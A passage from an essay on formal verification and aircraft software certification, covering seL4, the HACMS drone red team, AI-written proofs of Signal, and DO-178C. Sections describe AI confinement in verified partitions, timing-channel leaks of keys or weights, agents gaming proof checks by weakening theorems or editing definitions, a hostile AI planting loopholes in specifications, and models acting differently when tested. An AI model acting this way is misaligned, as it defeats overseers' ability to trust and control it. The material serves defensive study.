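seL4's developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. Suppose two programs share a processor but have no permission to communicate. One can send a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, or a 0 by leaving the cache alone. The other program measures how long its own memory reads take, and they take longer after a 1. No message passes through the kernel, so the proof doesn't rule this out. Spectre leaks data through this kind of timing channel. Some x86 and ARM processors have no instruction for clearing all the state that programs share, so no kernel can close every timing channel on them. The rowhammer attack, which alters memory without writing to it, would violate the assumption about hardware.

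The list still makes the kernel much easier to trust, because reviewers can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of low-level code and a few claims about the machine.

### Hackers against a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether verified software could keep hackers out of real vehicles. Fisher and colleagues, who managed it, describe work on a hobbyist quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

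A group of professional hackers, the Red Team, had six weeks to attack the vehicles, with access to the source code and documents. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, they also attended design meetings. The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access. In the first round, the Red Team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they also took control of the Little Bird, which Boeing's engineers had been confident nobody could hack.

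The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to prevent common memory errors, and proved three things about the system:

- Its software never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. (An enemy can still jam the radio so that messages don't arrive.)

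These three properties are much weaker than the functional correctness of seL4, since a quadcopter could have them all and still fly badly, but they were enough to keep the Red Team out for another six weeks.

The next round tested a more realistic case, in which rewriting all the software is impractical. The researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and planned the flight, and divided the software into two partitions. One held the critical code, and the other held the camera software and Linux, a large unverified operating system. They gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The Red Team destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA reports that the Red Team repeated the attack while the Little Bird was in the air with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

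Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that a whole system can get much of its assurance from the kernel's isolation, so engineers don't have to verify every part of it.

DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but states that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. One aircraft could cross its geofence, the software boundary meant to contain it. Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how it slows down. DARPA had excluded much of communications security from the programme, and weaknesses remained there too. Some engineers had also misused the verification tools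 and could have believed they had guarantees that they didn't have.

None of the weaknesses Draper describes is an escape from a seL4 partition. The two crash and boundary failures came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted. Even a rule as simple as telling a vehicle to "stay inside this area" had a specification gap.

### Where verified software fails

Two research groups tested other verified programs to see where bugs remained. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different answer from the others, its compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid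 programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of them was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy wrote together with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The proof did not cover the whole compiler. Csmith found six silent mistranslations in the unverified front end, which prepares a program for the verified part. One involved the comparison

−1 ≤ (1 && x)

In C, the expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true whatever x is. CompCert's translation made it false. Two more bugs came from the formal model of a processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits.

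Yang and colleagues tested the CompCert compiler for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations in its verified middle section, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. They found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. They did find bugs in the front end, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one server crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program.

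| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before writing the new version, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require a server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
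| Protocols | 0 | |

Researchers demonstrated a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a bank ran its accounts on it and the network delivered a request to withdraw $100 twice, the bank might take the money twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think their specification had guaranteed otherwise.

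One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The code built a list by calling itself once for each entry, so it ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. But their results agree with Csmith's and with the 2026 tests of lean-zip. Proof worked very well where people applied it, and the bugs, including both the crash and the memory error in lean-zip, were outside the proof.

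### Putting an AI in a partition

Someone applying these methods to AI could try to verify the software that runs or confines a model, or the model itself. The first task closely resembles what the seL4 and HACMS teams did.

The kernel handles an AI model like any other program. The proof allows for programs that do anything with the memory they control, so it doesn't depend on how capable the model is or require anyone to understand its weights. If the assumptions hold, a superintelligence in a partition has no more access to the rest of the memory than the camera software had. A laboratory could keep an AI agent and its tools in one partition, and put the activity logs, the network connection and the off switch in others. The Red Team's attack from inside Linux resembles this situation fairly closely, since its members were hostile, skilled and familiar with the source code. However, they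 were humans with six weeks to work, and AI has since found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed.

The kernel enforces whatever permissions its owner sets. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and a verified kernel with the same settings would have allowed the same connection. The HACMS researchers reduced the risk of such mistakes by describing how the parts of a vehicle should be connected, proving properties of that description, and generating some of the connecting code from it. A similar approach could catch an unwanted internet connection if someone had specified that there should be none and the description included the real network.

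Today's AI hardware makes verification harder. Large models run on many processors at once, while the 2009 proof covers only one. The specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic read and write memory directly, so their drivers would have to be verified or isolated from the rest of the system.

How much a timing channel matters depends on the size of the secret to be stolen. An AI that could leak one bit per second to an accomplice on the same machine could send a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to send a terabyte of model weights.

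Even if an AI is perfectly isolated, people still have to decide what to do with its answers. The Red Team could not touch the helicopter's controls from the camera partition, but an attacker there could still have sent the operator a false picture. The kernel controls which partitions can exchange messages but cannot check whether the messages are true. Developers could confine a chess program very tightly because it only needs to send out a move, but a coding agent produces programs that people will run elsewhere, with whatever permissions those people grant. Proof-carrying code could help with those programs, but only for properties someone has specified.

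### Proving things about the model

Verifying the model itself is much less like verifying seL4. The seL4 team divided its proof by function, and for each function it could state what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A trained network has no parts with stated jobs, so nobody can divide a proof about it this way.

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took 13 person-years when the CompCert compiler, also a practical product, took three. A compiler's correctness is easy to state, because the output must behave as the source does, whereas a microkernel's correctness takes a long specification. Compilers also consist of separate stages that people can verify one by one, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. A large language model seems far harder than seL4 both to specify and to divide into parts that can be verified separately.

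Their advice to other projects includes "Don't verify existing code artefacts", because developers who know that they must produce a proof make choices that keep it manageable. A trained network is an existing artefact in this sense. Training selects weights that score well, whether or not they are easy to reason about. Further training can also change every weight at once, whereas re-verifying seL4 after a change to only 5% of its code took a person-year.

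AI may soon greatly reduce the labour of proof, which would remove the objection about person-years, but people would still have to supply the specification. People can already prove some narrow facts about networks, for instance that small changes to a particular image won't alter how a classifier labels it. A small verified program around the model can enforce many other precise rules, such as "never send a message to this address", without any proof about the weights. The HACMS geofence worked like this, overriding the rest of the software whether a hacker or an ordinary bug had sent the aircraft off course. Honesty and good intentions are much harder to enforce from outside, and nobody yet knows how to specify them either.

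## Proofs written by AI and what must still be trusted

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI making proofs easy enough to produce that people can demand one for every important program. In 2023, AI's ability to do this was a forecast. By late 2026, AI agents were writing machine-checked proofs about widely used software, and the largest of these projects concerned the Signal messaging protocol.

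### Signal, down to the machine code

libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, and that WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how a Google team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used AI agents to prove that the library's compiled code has several security properties.

Two of these properties limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose, to simplify, that two phones share a secret key and replace it with its one-way hash after every message. A thief who copies the fifth key can't run the hash backwards to get the fourth, so earlier messages stay private. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. The thief can still compute the sixth key and all later ones, so the phones regularly mix in a fresh secret from a new exchange. After that, the thief can't compute the new keys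 unless they still have access to the phone and can see the fresh secret too. This is post-compromise security. The proofs cover both properties, as well as authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that opens a conversation.

The work went roughly as follows, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*:

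1. Agents wrote a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of the Arm processors in most phones, and of how a Linux program uses memory and system calls.
2. Researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
3. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model searched for proofs. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it as a proof of the approved specification.
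4. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

All this took four weeks. If "codebase" means the whole Lean development, 1% of it is about 65,000 lines, which is still a lot for people to read carefully in that time.

The proofs total about 6.5 million lines. About 1.2 million cover the mathematics of the protocol, and the other 5.3 million connect that mathematics to individual machine instructions. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Chaudhuri and colleagues call them the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

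The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Appel and colleagues needed fewer than 2,700 lines for their proof checker and its specification. At the rate they quoted for early web browsers, one security bug per 3,000 lines, 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine mistakes. That rate may be too pessimistic for the processor description, since engineers can compare its results with those of a real chip running the same instructions, but they have no such reference for a security goal.

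The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. The exercise also tests the specification, because a specification that permitted the bugs could not have exposed them. IronFleet's specification failed a test of this kind when researchers removed its protection against duplicate requests. But DeepMind's team knew about both bugs in advance, and the specification could still permit bugs that nobody has found.

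The theorems cover only part of what Signal's users depend on. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* reports that the team left out group conversations, accounts used on several devices, some of the protections against quantum computers, and the rest of the app. The proofs also assume that certain low-level cryptographic functions are secure, without examining their code. Tom's Hardware notes that adding code to the app to copy messages would probably not violate any of the theorems.

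### The price of a proof

Other projects have worked on the low-level functions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher and curve25519-dalek, a library for elliptic-curve arithmetic. It changed no executable code in either.

CryptoProver starts from contracts, which state what the functions called by outside programs must do, and from a fixed library of trusted facts about arithmetic. The AI writes everything in between, including the specifications of internal functions and the loop invariants, which Necula and Lee had to supply by hand. Nobody needs to trust these intermediate statements, because the AI can't prove a false one and can't use one that is too weak to prove the contract.

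Given the contracts and the trusted library, full verification took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model charges. For curve25519-dalek, the verification covers the portable code but not the faster versions that use processor instructions for handling several numbers at once.

Microsoft is verifying parts of SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification, translate the code (written in the programming language Rust) into a mathematical model, and prove that the two agree. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents using the same tools produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust.

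By comparison, the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proof amount to about two and a half hours of expert work per line of C. This comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it should, because a kernel's parts depend heavily on each other, whereas a hash function and a cipher can be verified separately. Standards bodies have also already published precise descriptions of what such functions should compute.

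Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, provides a closer comparison. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days with the help of Anthropic's Claude, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Reasoning about calls from one function to another, for example, took two days. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks, though they had the original proof to follow.

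Repairing proofs when code changes may matter as much as writing them. When a small change can take a person-year of proof repair, as one did with seL4, developers have a strong reason to leave verified software alone. SymCrypt's engineers keep rewriting their code to run faster on particular hardware, and the proofs have to be updated to match. Slides by Leo de Moura, who created Lean, quote Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it".

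Benchmarks show the same trend. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they named vericoding. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. More recently, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's Aleph system proved 94% of 100 tasks from real software, compared with 69% for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Aleph also scored 100% on Verina, another verification benchmark. These are different sets of problems, so the gap between 27% and 94% doesn't measure progress exactly, but there is little doubt that AI systems are getting better at these proofs.

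Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose what the Signal proofs cost, and that the team had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. The project took four weeks, but it could have been cheap or very expensive, depending on how many agents ran and how many experts reviewed their work.

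The earlier verification is part of Signal Shot, a public project that the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and Lean FRO launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the whole application in Lean. Tegmark, presenting the foundation's work, shows a map of the dependencies between functions in curve25519-dalek and which functions already have proofs, with the remaining work listed as public tasks. DeepMind's result covers a large part of the protocol, but the application, where messages exist in readable form, has not yet been verified.

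### Keeping the prover honest

An AI agent rewarded for passing a check may look for the easiest way to pass, whereas a person who writes a proof by hand usually wants it to be right. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) lists ways agents might game such a check: weakening the theorem, editing a definition it uses, adding a convenient axiom, or switching off part of the checking.

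The sorting routine from the start shows why definitions matter. Suppose the theorem is "for every list L, the output is sorted and is a permutation of L". An agent could edit the definition of "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted, and the definition of "permutation" so that any list counts as a permutation of any other. The theorem's wording would not change, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but the routine could return any list.

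The quantum project therefore keeps the real check out of the agents' reach. A separate program replays each submission in a clean environment and compares it with a frozen copy of the specification. The submission passes only if:

- the theorem and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, match the frozen copy;
- the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and none of the placeholders that let an unfinished proof through;
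- the cost that the agents claim for their quantum program is the cost they proved.

People then need to audit only the specification, and they revise it if an agent finds a loophole. Necula and Lee's receiver recalculated the verification condition for the same reason.

Comparing theorems doesn't help if the kernel itself accepts a false proof, as Lean's did in July 2026. Such a flaw is more dangerous when AI writes the proofs. Agents that try millions of approaches and keep whatever the kernel accepts may come across the flaw without intending to cheat. People might notice an odd step in a ten-page proof, but nobody will read a proof that is 6.5 million lines long.

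One defence is to run the same proof through several checkers. Lean can export its proofs in a simple format, and programmers have written separate kernels that check these exports, including nanoda. A forged proof then has to exploit a flaw in each checker, which is very unlikely if their flaws are unrelated.

Flaws in separately written programs are often related, though. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran them on a million tests and found that several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard cases. Proof checkers for the same logic also share its rules, so a mistake in the rules would affect every correct implementation.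 AI could make shared flaws more common if developers ask the same model to write all their supposedly independent checkers.

Many verification tools have no small kernel. Verus, which CryptoProver uses, translates verification problems into logic and passes them to a solver, a large program that searches for a counterexample and reports whether one exists. Users have to trust the solver's result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) addresses this weakness by having AI agents build verified checkers for the results of untrusted solvers. This is a good use of easily produced proofs, since each new checker reduces what people must trust.

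Errors can also arise when code is translated into a proof language. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate Rust code into Lean and use two AI systems to prove theorems about the translation. They write that AI output can't compromise soundness because the kernel checks every proof. That is true of the proofs, but a mistranslation would produce a valid theorem about a different program. Symbolic Software's *Applied Cryptography* reports five demonstration exploits of such gaps in hax, one of the available translators. In those cases hax was translating into F*, another proof language, and the verified model differed from the code that people ran.

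Signal Shot also translates Rust into Lean, using a tool called Aeneas. In slides from before the launch, de Moura presents the compression program lean-zip as a model for the project. Lean-zip's bugs turned out to be outside its proofs. DeepMind's team avoided the translator by working on the compiled program, but had to trust a description of the processor instead. Most of the team's 6.5 million lines relate the program to that description.

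### Deciding what to prove

Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson, that once proofs take little effort, "the hard question is what to prove". Even cryptographers' published accounts of the protocol were hard to match to real code, so writing the specifications also rigorously tested those accounts.

In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion after trying to avoid writing specifications. Many open-source projects have fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random inputs to a library to try to crash it. A system called OSS-Verify turns each harness into the theorem "this program never crashes" and has an AI agent prove it. In one case, the system can prove that a harness doesn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Yet the library has an error that makes it read memory it shouldn't, which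 any program can trigger by reading twice from the same open file or stream. The theorem is still true because the harness never does this, so proving it doesn't show that the library is safe.

Lim and colleagues want an agent to study the library's code and documentation and work out its usage contract, which states the order in which calls may be made and the values a program may pass. The theorem would then cover every program that keeps to the contract. This is much better than covering a single scenario, but it depends on the agent getting the contract right. If the agent wrongly decides that reading twice is forbidden, the proof still succeeds and the error remains.

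AI-written specifications can contain worse mistakes than omissions. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a protocol in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of bits and want to agree on a shared secret key. An early AI-written version computed the key by hashing both strings together, although neither person had access to both. Nobody could have carried out this protocol, but Lean could still have accepted a valid proof that it was secure. Review caught the mistake. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, have warned that specifications written by AI can give false confidence, as a security proof for this protocol would have.

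According to Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), the central difficulty in making AI-written code reliable is turning what people ask for in ordinary language into statements that a machine can check. A proof checker can compare code with a specification, but only the person who wanted the program can confirm that the specification is right, and that person may be unable to read Lean. Concrete examples help because a user who would miss the error in a formal definition of sorting can easily see that returning an empty list for 3, 1, 2 is wrong.

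Another way to reduce the burden is to reuse definitions. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), AI agents design protocols that keep several computers in agreement, and prove the protocols safe in Lean. Experts write the safety properties in advance, and all the protocols share a set of definitions. Once people have checked these definitions, they need to examine only what is specific to each protocol. They still do this by hand. Adding detail to the model can bring in incidental engineering choices without making it more faithful.

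Some developers don't expect any specification to be complete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats the AI agent as an unreliable producer and supplements proof with weaker checks. Tests with known answers compare the program's output with published values. Other tests connect the program to independent implementations such as OpenSSL, which can reveal a misreading of the protocol shared by the code and its specification. Timing tests check for the kind of leak that Kocher exploited. According to CyberScoop, Apple's engineers could not prove everything about their cryptographic code with the tools available, and concluded that combining proof with conventional testing gives the strongest assurance.

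AI can help with all of this, but people can safely leave only part of the specification to it. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind rejects having AI generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

### Cheap proof and AI systems

Proofs used to take so much work that there was good reason to doubt verified software would ever play much part in controlling AI. A laboratory that wanted to confine its models would need to verify far more than a kernel, including device drivers and the software that grants permissions. At seL4's rates, this would have taken many decades of expert work. It now looks like a project that a well-funded company could finish, at least for the parts whose job engineers can state precisely. Amazon's Cedar, which decides whether a user or program may perform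 an action, is one such part and already has proofs in Lean. According to De Moura's slides, proving the soundness of its validator took 18 person-days.

After their work on drones, the HACMS managers advised against verifying existing code. AI also weakens that advice by making proofs easier to produce. DeepMind's provers could handle libsignal even though its programmers had not written it for them. This might raise hopes that enough proof-writing agents could handle a trained network too.

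AI provers might prove more of the narrow facts about networks that people can already state. But in their work on libsignal, DeepMind's researchers found the specification harder than the proof, even though the functions had stated jobs, the protocol was published, and cryptographers had spent years deciding what "forward secrecy" should mean. There is no agreed definition of "does not mislead its operators" to translate into Lean, and faster proof search doesn't produce one.

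The division of labour in these projects also affects how well they protect against a hostile AI. The kernel guards against a dishonest prover, but an AI that helps write the specification could get around it by leaving out a clause or wording a definition to permit one extra case. Every later proof would still be valid. In the Signal project, people reviewed 26,000 lines with no reason to suspect the models of deceiving them. Reviewers who did suspect deception would need to read more slowly, write the most important definitions themselves, and test each one with examples that ought to fail.

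## Aircraft software certification

The team that verified Signal's protocol decided for itself how carefully people should read the specifications. Aviation rules set such requirements in advance. Programs that could cause more harm need more checking, and people other than the author must do more of it.

The standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, completed it in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept compliance with it as one way to meet their safety rules for software.

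### From hazards to software levels

Certification starts with the aircraft rather than the software. Engineers list each function and ask what would happen if it stopped working, or worked when it shouldn't. Thrust reversers, for example, redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If they fail to open, the aircraft needs more runway, but one that opens in flight can destroy the aircraft. This happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, killing all 223 people on board.

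The worst effect of a failure determines its severity class, and the class determines the level of any software that could cause the failure. An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, such as that every requirement has a test.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives (number needing independent checks) | How much code the tests must exercise |
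|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | below 10^−9 | 71 (30) | Each input to each decision, separately |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | below 10^−7 | 69 (18) | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | below 10^−5 | 62 (5) | Each statement |
| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload or some inconvenience | below 10^−3 | 26 (2) | No requirement |
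| E | No effect on safety | none | 0 | No requirement |

Developers derive the software's requirements from the aircraft's, break them into more detailed ones, and write code and tests for those. They record the links between these levels in both directions. An inspector can point to any line of code and ask which requirement it serves, and the developer has to remove or justify a line that serves none.

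Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. If the tests missed a part, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Level A software must meet the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each input to a decision can change the outcome by itself.

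Suppose the software opens the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. MC/DC needs three tests:

| Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The outcome changes between the top two rows, which differ only in the wheels, and between the top and bottom rows, which differ only in the lever. At level B, two tests would be enough, one with both conditions true and one with both false. A program written with "or" instead of "and" would pass both of those tests. The MC/DC test in the middle row would catch the mistake, because the program would open the reversers in the air.

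MC/DC usually needs n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, whereas testing every combination takes 2^n. With ten inputs, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024, so MC/DC can miss some errors. Critics have also complained that it is very expensive and that there is little evidence of how much safety it adds.

The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method of proof must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some tests of individual routines on the A380. Developers who replace tests with proofs have no coverage measurements for that code, so they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program does nothing unintended. They still run some tests on the real computer, because a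 proof relies on a model of the hardware.

### One failure in a billion hours

DO-178C governs how developers work and what evidence they keep, but it doesn't establish how often the finished software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage explaining that the standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

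Testing can't fill the gap for catastrophic failures. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10^−9, a tester needs a run without failures that is long enough for a system with λ = 10^−9 to have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = (ln 20)/10^−9 ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours

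That is about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and the count would have to start again after any change to the software.

Two papers published in 1993 made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Ten copies of a system that met this target, running at once, would take more than 100,000 years on average to produce one failure. They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as bugs were removed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would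 take hundreds of thousands of years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They put its chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion.

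Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods, which bears directly on DO-178C. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous projects, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far from certainty for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people. They thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. In 1993 they believed it could not yet do so for any problem, but the seL4 kernel is arguably an example now.

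The target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But they note that the official figure of 10^−9 excludes software faults. Regulators approve software without a measured failure rate. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior British official, Brian Perry, admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Much of the evidence that airliner software is safe enough has come from flights made after it was certified.

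Requiring AI to meet aviation's numerical standard therefore means requiring something that aviation has never demonstrated for its own software. AI developers are better placed to try in one respect, because they can run many tests quickly. Butler and Finelli observed that the required time shrinks if a system rarely receives inputs in service but engineers can test it quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. An AI developer can run huge numbers of copies at once, so a large company could run three billion test conversations. However, someone has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, the conversations must resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently because it detects the test.

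### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights a single sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS, working as its requirements specified, pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

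The mistakes were in the requirements and the hazard assessment. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Its simulator tests did not include the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Because of this rating, Boeing also did not have to do more detailed analyses, which might have revealed how much depended on one sensor.

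Better coding would not have prevented this. An inspector could have traced every line of code to a requirement, and MC/DC tests would have confirmed that the program responded to the sensor as intended. In NASA's terms, this was a failure of validation rather than verification.

Independent review was also weaker than it looked, because the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The new version of MCAS compares readings from two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly.

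### Rules for learned components

DO-178C works because programmers write each line of code for a reason. Engineers can require a neural network to find the runway in camera images taken in light fog, but nobody can identify the weights that meet this requirement. Engineers can only point to foggy pictures in the training data and hope that the network has learned from them how to find the runway in fog.

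Code coverage also can't distinguish a good neural network from one trained on the wrong images. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with very few decisions, so a handful of images might exercise all of it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study by the engineering standards body SAE International, examines why existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA sees the same difficulty, because its normal process relies on a designer who can readily explain every aspect of the design.

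EASA has done the most to write new rules. Its guidance, first issued in 2021, distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that works alongside them or acts by itself. It asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system may operate. DO-178C has developers trace requirements to code, whereas EASA wants evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on examples outside its training data.

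In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. When EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, the third issue of its guidance was also still a proposal.

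The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles and plans instead of requirements. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the agency admits the industry lacks a method for assuring AI safety.

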